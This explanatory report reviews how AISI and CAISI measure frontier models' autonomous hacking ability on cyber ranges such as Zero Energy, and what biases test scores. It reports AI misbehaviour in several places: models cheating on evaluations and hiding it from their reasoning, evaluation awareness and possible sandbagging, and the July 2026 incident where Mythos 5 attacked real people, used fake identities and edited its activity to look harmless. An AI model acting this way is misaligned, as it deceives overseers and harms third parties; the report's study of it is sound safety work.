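AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't rerun them, check the human completion times or judge whether the eight-hour tasks are harder than the rest. AISI's estimate that open models were six to ten months behind in 2025 also comes from internal tests, so nobody else can check how much the lag has narrowed.

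The institutes sometimes withhold the names of models as well. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the Kimi K3 assessment identified the leading American models only as a group, with an average ExploitBench score of 76.2%. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2% two weeks earlier, so the group presumably contained newer and stronger models, but readers can't tell which ones or how much they differed.

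CAISI also works with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. Its own remit covers unclassified work, so the public may see only part of what the US government knows about these models.

Keeping tasks secret does make scores more trustworthy in one respect, because a model can't have seen the answers in training. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI built and kept private. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public, so GLM-5.2's cyber scores could be inflated in the same way. It is some reassurance that the model also scored level with Opus 4.6 on AISI's undisclosed tasks.

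## Can models break into a whole network on their own?

Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and an attacker who gets one wrong has to notice and try something else. AISI's short tasks don't test this, so AISI also runs models on cyber ranges. There, a model receives a goal and has to plan the attack, link the steps and recover from failures without human help.

Recovering from mistakes matters more as attacks get longer. A model that had an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, without retries, would finish a 32-step attack less than once in a thousand attempts. To finish 30% of the time, it would need about a 96% chance at each step. A model that often completes a long range must therefore be either very reliable or good at correcting its own mistakes.

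Ranges can also include weaknesses that a test of a single program would miss. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, tested Claude Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. XBOW found that many vulnerabilities come from how an organisation configures its software, or from how individually secure components interact. Losing access to the running system hurt the model's results more than losing the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code.

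### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network with weak defences. AISI left a route through it for models to find. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

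The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but no model solved it until the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and the early version of Mythos Preview had both got stuck on the ordinary IT steps before the control system. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about whether they could attack industrial equipment.

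| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Not solved |

AISI has published two different results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from dig.watch, gives 2 successful attempts out of 10, the figure in AISI's first report on the model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives 3 out of 10, from AISI's later report on Mythos Preview. The later figure may be for a different version of the model, because The Decoder refers to "GPT-5.5-Cyber" when describing the chart that accompanied it. AISI may also have repeated the test.

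The difference is only one success in ten attempts, which could easily be luck. Even Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is some further evidence that the later version was stronger.

Neither range had active defenders or security monitoring, and the tests did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms on a real network. AISI therefore kept its April conclusion narrow, writing that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network.

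### Zero Energy

AISI then built a range called Zero Energy, which was meant to stay difficult for longer. In a post on 1 December, it reported how three OpenAI models performed on the range.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and follows many standard defensive practices. Most importantly, AISI did not plant a route for the models to find.

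A range with a planted route is certain to have a solution, but the designers of Zero Energy did not know of a way through it. Success there is therefore much better evidence that a model can find weaknesses that experts have missed.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
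| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Headlines focused on this run, but the median run took almost three times as long. If the median cost is typical, AISI spent about $2,000 on all 12 runs, which is still very cheap for attacking a network that took a team of specialists five months to build.

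The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost less mainly because it finished sooner. Its median cost divided by its median time is about $11 an hour, compared with about $10 for GPT-6 Astra.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months AISI spent building the range don't show how long human attackers would take to get through it. Some coverage had compared those five months with the five-hour run. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but says it can't put a precise number on the difference.

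According to AISI, both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, instead of only applying known techniques. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. This approach helps explain how the models managed without a planted route, since familiar methods alone would have had less chance on a network that experts had designed to resist them.

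Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve Zero Energy reliably, although the true success rate could be as low as about 74%. It is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs used the same one and a single weakness that its designers overlooked could explain every success. One run on each of 12 different networks would have been far more informative about how many companies are at risk, but that would be very expensive because one network takes five months to build.

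### The accidental foothold

AISI misconfigured the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network.

The results therefore don't show that either Astra model could have broken into Zero Energy from outside, which may be the harder part of attacking a well-run company.

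AISI's paper on the test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to find out whether models could discover and exploit a route through a professionally reviewed network where nobody had planted one. The misconfiguration only partly undermines the test. Both models got from a foothold to the final goal in every completed run, without credentials or human help. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same extra access and still failed, so that access wasn't enough on its own.

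The comparison with The Last Ones is also still fairly sound, because AISI's conclusion from that range likewise applied only to networks the attacker could already reach. In April, the best model completed a weakly defended network with a planted route in less than a third of its attempts. By November, a model could get through a better-defended network with no planted route every time. The labs and networks were different, so we can't calculate a precise rate of progress from these results, but the foothold can't explain the improvement.

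It is less clear how much the extra access helped after the start. If it only saved the models from having to break in, the rest of the attack was as hard as Zero Energy's designers intended. If it also opened systems the models would otherwise have had to break into later, the whole attack was easier than intended. Real companies make access mistakes too, so a network with one isn't unrealistic, but it isn't the hardened network AISI set out to test.

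AISI plans to settle this with the next version of the range, which will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. If the models succeed as often from the foothold as they did in November, the misconfiguration probably made little difference to the later stages. The runs from outside will provide the missing evidence on whether models can break in.

The range was also smaller than most real company networks, and it had no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the attack harder, because there were fewer ways in, or easier, because there was less to search. Unlike real attackers, the models had no internet access. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access after agents acted against real people in an earlier test.

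AISI says the results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true of what the models can do under these conditions, because more time or better tools could only have helped them. But they could succeed less often against a real company, where someone might notice the attack and stop it.

### Would defenders have stopped them?

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. After Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, AISI said it was building tests with active defences. Zero Energy's automated controls are a step towards that, but a person who can investigate something odd and disconnect a machine is much harder to plan around than a control that follows fixed rules.

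A security team would probably have had a reasonable chance of detecting these attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra more than 40, so a team on duty around the clock would have had at least one full shift to notice a typical attack. Experimenting on a network probably also leaves many traces, as Google's analysts noted about AI frameworks used in real attacks.

On the other hand, the models had no reason to be careful. A model that knew defenders were watching might work more slowly and quietly, but these runs don't show how much less successful that would make it. Many companies also have nobody watching at night or on weekends, and a five-hour attack could finish between closing time and the next morning.

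The best available evidence on evasion comes from Irregular, the security company that also helped AISI build some of its short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of single-skill challenge.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
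| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra is better at attacking than GPT-5.6 Sol but hardly better at evading detection. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Better evasion probably doesn't explain that improvement. Evasion may therefore be what limits these models against a company with a competent security team.

This evidence is limited because testing evasion in isolation is not the same as testing whether a model can hide from people for fifteen hours, and because the scores don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra. The lack of progress on evasion is more striking because those scores had plenty of room to rise, while the attack scores had little or none.

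Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but failed against "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's result, since GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy, which AISI describes as its most secure range, every time. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations set different standards. Zero Energy follows many good practices, but a network that does so can still have weaknesses, and the models started with a foothold. Irregular's hardest targets may also have been harder than Zero Energy. Until both organisations test the same model on the same targets, the word "hardened" is too vague to give either conclusion much support.

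### Safeguards and the "Critical" rating

AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and it says the results don't reflect performance in public use. AISI ran its GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for users seeking broader access. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security professionals, through its Daybreak programme, and monitors its use.

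An ordinary customer therefore couldn't expect to repeat the Zero Energy result by asking the public model to attack a company. AISI's test didn't measure how difficult it would be to get round the safeguards.

The protection may also be temporary. If open-weight models still lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimated in July, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027, and any user could remove its safeguards. These dates are a rough guide, not a forecast, because some developers may try to remove dangerous skills before release, as Moonshot says it did.

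OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. One criterion for this rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. AISI says that its results support the rating and that the models met this criterion.

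The evidence for this is strong but incomplete. The models clearly devised a new attack, because there was no planted one to follow. Whether they carried it out from beginning to end is more doubtful, since the misconfiguration let them skip at least part of the beginning. Treating the models as Critical still seems sensible, because OpenAI would lose relatively little by being too cautious, while waiting for a perfect test would leave them less protected.

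### What the NCSC asks organisations to do

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results. Its post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, says that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the post asks organisations to reassess their cyber risk, expose fewer systems to the internet, and install patches within hours.

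Reducing exposure is good advice whatever one thinks of Zero Energy, because an attacker can't directly reach a system that isn't online. But it deals with the part of an attack that the test failed to measure. The November runs apply more directly to what happens after an attacker gets in, so they more strongly support dividing up internal networks, limiting what each account can reach and having someone watch for intruders.

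Patching within hours would be a huge change for most organisations, which often take weeks. The target is proportionate to the threat, given how quickly Mythos Preview built exploits from Windows patches, but few organisations could meet it for every update. It makes most sense for systems that face the internet. Patches also don't fix network misconfigurations, which XBOW found to be a common source of weaknesses.

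The attacks that British organisations report are less sophisticated than those on Zero Energy. A week earlier, the NCSC had described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agent frameworks that security professionals had built for authorised testing, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left less room for error at organisations that neglected basic security.

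For most companies, the immediate danger is an attacker who uses AI to find an old, unpatched flaw, rather than a model that does original research inside a well-designed network. The same basic measures help against both, but they may not be enough against a model that can do what the Astra models did. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expected attacks to grow as a result and automated defences to struggle to keep up (Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026)). At the time, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported a marked rise two months later.

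## What makes a cyber test overstate or understate a model?

A model's score on a cyber test depends partly on how much text the testers let it process, which tools they give it, how many tries they count and whether anyone defends the target. Some of these choices make the score understate the model's abilities, and others make it overstate them. Few published scores come with enough detail to correct for these errors, but it is usually clear whether each one makes the score too high or too low.

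### Token budgets

The best-measured error is setting too small a token budget, which makes a test understate a model. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models released in November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically set, while older models benefited less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

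Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about five percentage points per doubling, so reaching 40% would take roughly 180 million tokens. Attempts with the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800 per model, which a government institute can easily afford.

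The token budget also affects the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens frontier models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either figure. AISI's longest task in May took an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. The 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier finding that Claude Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more within the same 2.5 million tokens.

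The rate of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the low-budget horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the high-budget horizon would double about every 2.9 months. Over a year, the first would grow about sixfold and the second about seventeenfold. This conversion is rough because the two estimates cover different periods, but a government that planned around the low-budget trend could badly underestimate progress.

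A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that models use thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack on a company network, with a cap below 30 million tokens. As models become able to do longer tasks, the same cap understates their ability more.

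More tokens don't improve results on every task. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. If so, low budgets are particularly misleading in cyber tests.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing a curve of scores at every budget and comparing models only at matching budgets. A curve is better than a single score at a very large budget because its low end shows what an attacker with little money could do. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

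### Harnesses, refusals and early versions

A weak harness also lowers scores. AISI uses a simple harness to measure time horizons so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The effect can be large. Changing the harness raised GLM-5.1's score on CyberGym by 15 points.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports a claim by David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, that its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin used additional training, human expertise and its own software harness, so nobody can tell how much the harness contributed. Armadin also has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells AI-driven attack testing. Still, a well-funded attacker could make the same kinds of improvements, and a test with a standard harness would underestimate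 that attacker.

Cyber tests may understate open-weight models more than closed ones. A harness developed with closed models may handle another model's tool use or output format badly, causing failures that have little to do with hacking. There seems to be no published estimate of the size of this effect. It could make open models look further behind than they are, so the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in July may be a slight overestimate.

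A model that refuses a task gets no credit for it, even if it could have done it. GPT-5.4, for example, refused 36 ExploitGym tasks. AISI therefore switches off developers' cyber filters when it wants to measure a model's underlying ability, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cyber tests. The resulting score is the right one for judging what would happen if someone stole the model or got around its safeguards.

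Tests before release can also understate a model, because the developer may still be improving it. The later version of Mythos Preview, for example, did better than the early one on both of AISI's first two ranges. A government that relied on the first result would have underestimated the model that Project Glasswing's partners received.

### One try or the best of many

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of building a working exploit on each independent try. It has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9^10), so it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

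| Chance of success per try | After 3 tries | After 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

"Pass@k" is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass rates of this kind are the main statistics AISI reports from its pre-release tests, according to its post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

Single-try and best-of-many scores are not comparable, because the number of tries can easily affect the score more than the model does. In the table, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would score 65% with ten tries, while a model five times as reliable would score only 50% with one. This makes it hard to combine published results, since ExploitGym allows one attempt, ExploitBench three and SCONE-bench eight.

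An average alone isn't enough to convert one kind of score into the other. If a model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 10% after one try and still 10% after ten. Real results fall between this case and independent attempts at equally hard tasks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws in its first three attempts at each and 16 in another three. If the flaws had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have exploited about 27 over all six attempts. It exploited 21, because it mostly succeeded on the same flaws again.

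Which score matters depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who builds an exploit against their own copy of the software can try as many times as they can pay for, so the best-of-many score is the better guide. Someone inside a monitored network may get only one chance. To avoid some of the confusion, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $100 on average, however many attempts the tester counts toward one score.

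AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the budget for each attempt grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It later rises as the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. A tester can save money by choosing the budget where the cost is lowest, but should also test larger budgets to find out what the model can do regardless of cost.

An attacker can also spend the same money on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that several short attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where a model works in an environment that changes as it acts. Their comparison didn't include cyber tasks, but hacking is much more like the second kind, so several short attempts are probably a poor substitute for one long one.

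### Answers that models have already seen

Scores are too high if the flaw, or a published exploit for it, was in the model's training data. Testers usually avoid this by using flaws that became public after the training data ended, as Anthropic did with Windows patches. This doesn't help if the model can find the answer during the test.

CAISI calls that second problem solution contamination. The answer may be online, or the testers may have left it in the test files by mistake. Cybench, a widely used set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions, is vulnerable because participants have posted many of the solutions. CAISI searched its old test records and found four Cybench attempts that had succeeded with an answer from the internet, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its predecessor o3. That was about 0.3% of the records, too few to affect the overall results much. But CAISI described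 the two models as more capable agents than the others, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Cutting off internet access prevents this but can understate a model's capability, because real attackers can look things up. AISI used to leave access on for that reason. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this was standard in AISI's cyber tests in the summer of 2026 but no longer is. The change was sensible on safety grounds, but it makes AISI's newer scores harder to compare with its older ones, because a model may do worse without internet access even if it is just as capable.

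### Prohibited shortcuts

In July 2026, AISI reported that all five models it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests, although it had not prompted them to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, taken to reach the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

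The rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Attempts in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum rates, because AISI used a language model to detect the cheating and it may have missed some. Small differences between the rates don't mean much, because with 475 attempts, chance alone could move GPT-5.4's rate by about three points in either direction. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, if AISI ran a similar number of attempts with each. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and it attributes the differences largely to how developers trained the models.

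The models tried to cheat by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, or probing the testing software for the answer. Most of these attempts probably failed. AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised the scores.

CAISI found that cheating produced the solution in at least 4.8% of attempts on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where models have to exploit known vulnerabilities (Hamin and Edelman, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*). The scoring program checked for a particular effect on the target, and models found ways to cause that effect without using the intended flaw. Several models did this on the same few tasks, which suggests that the cheating was largely due to how those tasks were designed. Models' success rates fell after the developers of CVE-Bench closed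 loopholes in the public version, according to *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

How much a 4.8% cheating rate matters depends on the model's overall score. Removing 4.8 points changes little if a model appears to succeed in 60% of attempts, but if it appears to succeed in only 10%, almost half of its successes are false. Cheating therefore distorts results most on hard tests, which governments rely on to spot new abilities. A second check on how the model succeeded, like ExploitGym's judge, can remove most of these false successes.

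Shortcuts can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model uses part of its token budget on a shortcut that fails, it has fewer tokens left for the real task. And if the testers throw out an attempt because the model cheated, they never learn whether it could have succeeded without cheating.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning at all in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40%. Testers have to check what the model did, which takes time. AISI says that cheating significantly affected a METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and warns that it can invalidate a test entirely.

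### Missing defenders

Most cyber tests have no defenders who could notice the attack and stop it. A model's score can accurately reflect what it did in the test but overstate what it would achieve against a company with a good security team. The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy all lacked defenders, and in Zero Energy a misconfiguration also gave the models a foothold.

Nobody knows how much testing without defenders raises scores, because AISI has yet to report results from a range with an active security team. Slater told Axios that testers are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. The lack of defenders could well raise scores more than any other error, since the best evidence on evasion shows little progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

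### Saturation

Saturated tests such as CyberGym and Cybench can no longer separate the best models. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every Cybench task. A stronger model therefore can't score higher on Cybench.

A perfect score also leaves a lot of uncertainty about a model's ability. If a model solves all 40 tasks in one attempt each, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 93% to 100%. Within that range, a model that fails 7% of the time is 70 times as likely to fail as one that fails 0.1% of the time. On the odds scale that CAISI uses, those two models are about 750 points apart, the same distance as between models that succeed 10% and 89% of the time.

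Time horizons become unreliable for the same reason. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so a horizon of 20 hours would fit those results about as well as one of 200 hours.

Saturation can also hide a jump in ability. Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, argued that the spring 2026 models were in line with long-term trends. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would reach 87% a year later. Mythos Preview scored 93%, which Meserole described as only slightly above the projection.

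But scores on that test cannot exceed 100%, so even an enormous jump would have looked modest, and the result is weak evidence against one. Mythos Preview failed 7% of the tasks, about half the 13% implied by the forecast. Epoch AI's cyber index, which includes harder tests, put the model about seven months ahead of the trend.

Axios cites a warning in Stanford's latest AI Index that tests meant to challenge models for years now become too easy within months.

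### Models that suspect a test

Frontier models increasingly consider whether they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one AISI test, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested, or how often that suspicion changed what it did.

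Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only that 43% of the audits showed such signs can't tell whether the model would behave slightly or very differently in real use.

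A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters much more for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A working exploit for a hard vulnerability proves the ability whether or not the model suspected a test. But a model can easily refrain from doing harm because it suspects that someone is watching. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, warns that such a model may appear benign in an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. If a model suspected it was being tested, its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

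*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testers should treat harmful actions as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 went outside its assigned task and attempted an attack on real people. When AISI investigated with simulated versions of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

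According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it. The improvement should carry over to real use if it comes from training, but it might not if the models were aware of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to get through Zero Energy is not disputed, because it did so in all 12 runs.

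A model that suspects its abilities are being tested might deliberately do badly to appear less dangerous. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien calls this sandbagging. It could explain a failure but not a success, so a low score from a model that often suspects tests deserves more doubt than a high one, especially if the same model does well on similar tasks that look harmless.

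## How should models be tested against real systems?

Testing a model on a simulated network harms no one, but it leaves some doubt about how well the model would do against a real one. A test on a real system would remove much of that doubt, at the risk that the model might delete data, interrupt a service or attack someone who never agreed to take part.

A model that completes a task can certainly do at least that much, and testers can estimate how it would do on similar tasks from the same set. But it isn't clear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. AISI's Zero Energy range reduced this doubt because it had no planted attack path, which Zorz (2026) also emphasises in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. However, the range was still a fictional company with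 no real users.

Testers have several options between a simulation and somebody else's live network. They can use a private copy of real software, as Epoch AI did with Firefox. They can also scan a live service's source code without touching the service, or test systems they own.

AISI tried the last option in a short exercise on its own cloud systems, using frontier models to look for misconfigurations, and found some. The results were more conclusive and useful when people put more effort into building an automated test or guiding the model. Because AISI owned the platform, it could authorise the test and fix what the models found.

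### The UK government's hackathons

A larger exercise covered nine British government organisations. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran weekly hackathons for a month in 2026. Teams worked with specialists from AISI and the NCSC, using frontier models to look for vulnerabilities. According to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding.

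The teams scanned source code that the government had already published. Some of it supports live public services, but the government describes no attacks on those services. Scanning the code was much safer than a live test. The exercise was also quicker to arrange because the code was public, so departments could send it to the companies that run the models with little extra review.

Each team built its own tools. One team ran every repository through six AI agents, each of which challenged the previous agent's conclusions. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after identifying a backup safeguard. A team member then checked every line, confirmed whether the weakness was exposed and dealt with false positives. Another team ran conventional scanners first and had models treat the output as leads. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions.

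The findings included critical weaknesses that could have let an attacker bypass a login, read private data or run code remotely. One was in an old automated workflow that supported a key digital service. An outsider could have run code on the machine that handled the workflow, and perhaps then tampered with the service's code.

Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, along with high-risk ones they judged exploitable, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, wrote that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities". But the UK government's own account doesn't give the number of fixes, and some of the findings were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had other controls against.

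The exercise shows that models can find serious flaws in real public-sector code at a low price. It doesn't show what share of the flaws the models found. The teams also didn't publish a false-positive rate, a breakdown by severity, or a comparison with what they would have found using conventional tools. The price excludes the teams' time. If a specialist costing £50 an hour had spent one hour on each finding, the checking would have cost about £20,000, more than the tokens did.

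The government also concluded that how people use a model matters more than which model they choose, and that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well. It based this partly on AISI's research. The hackathons alone are weak evidence for it, because the teams built different tools and the government published no results for individual models. The conclusion also applies only to scanning. On Zero Energy, where a model had to carry out an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded.

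A second phase will add more departments, more models and closed-source code. The closed-source code may well contain more flaws than the first phase would suggest, because departments scrutinise code before they publish it.

### AISI's incident in July 2026

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data on 28 July leaving a system that was running a cyber test. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

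In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

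Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. If the runs had been independent, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But one agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs therefore can't be treated as independent evidence of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way.

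The agents had internet access because AISI wanted them to be able to download tools as a real attacker would, not because they had broken out of the test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider that risk as models improved.

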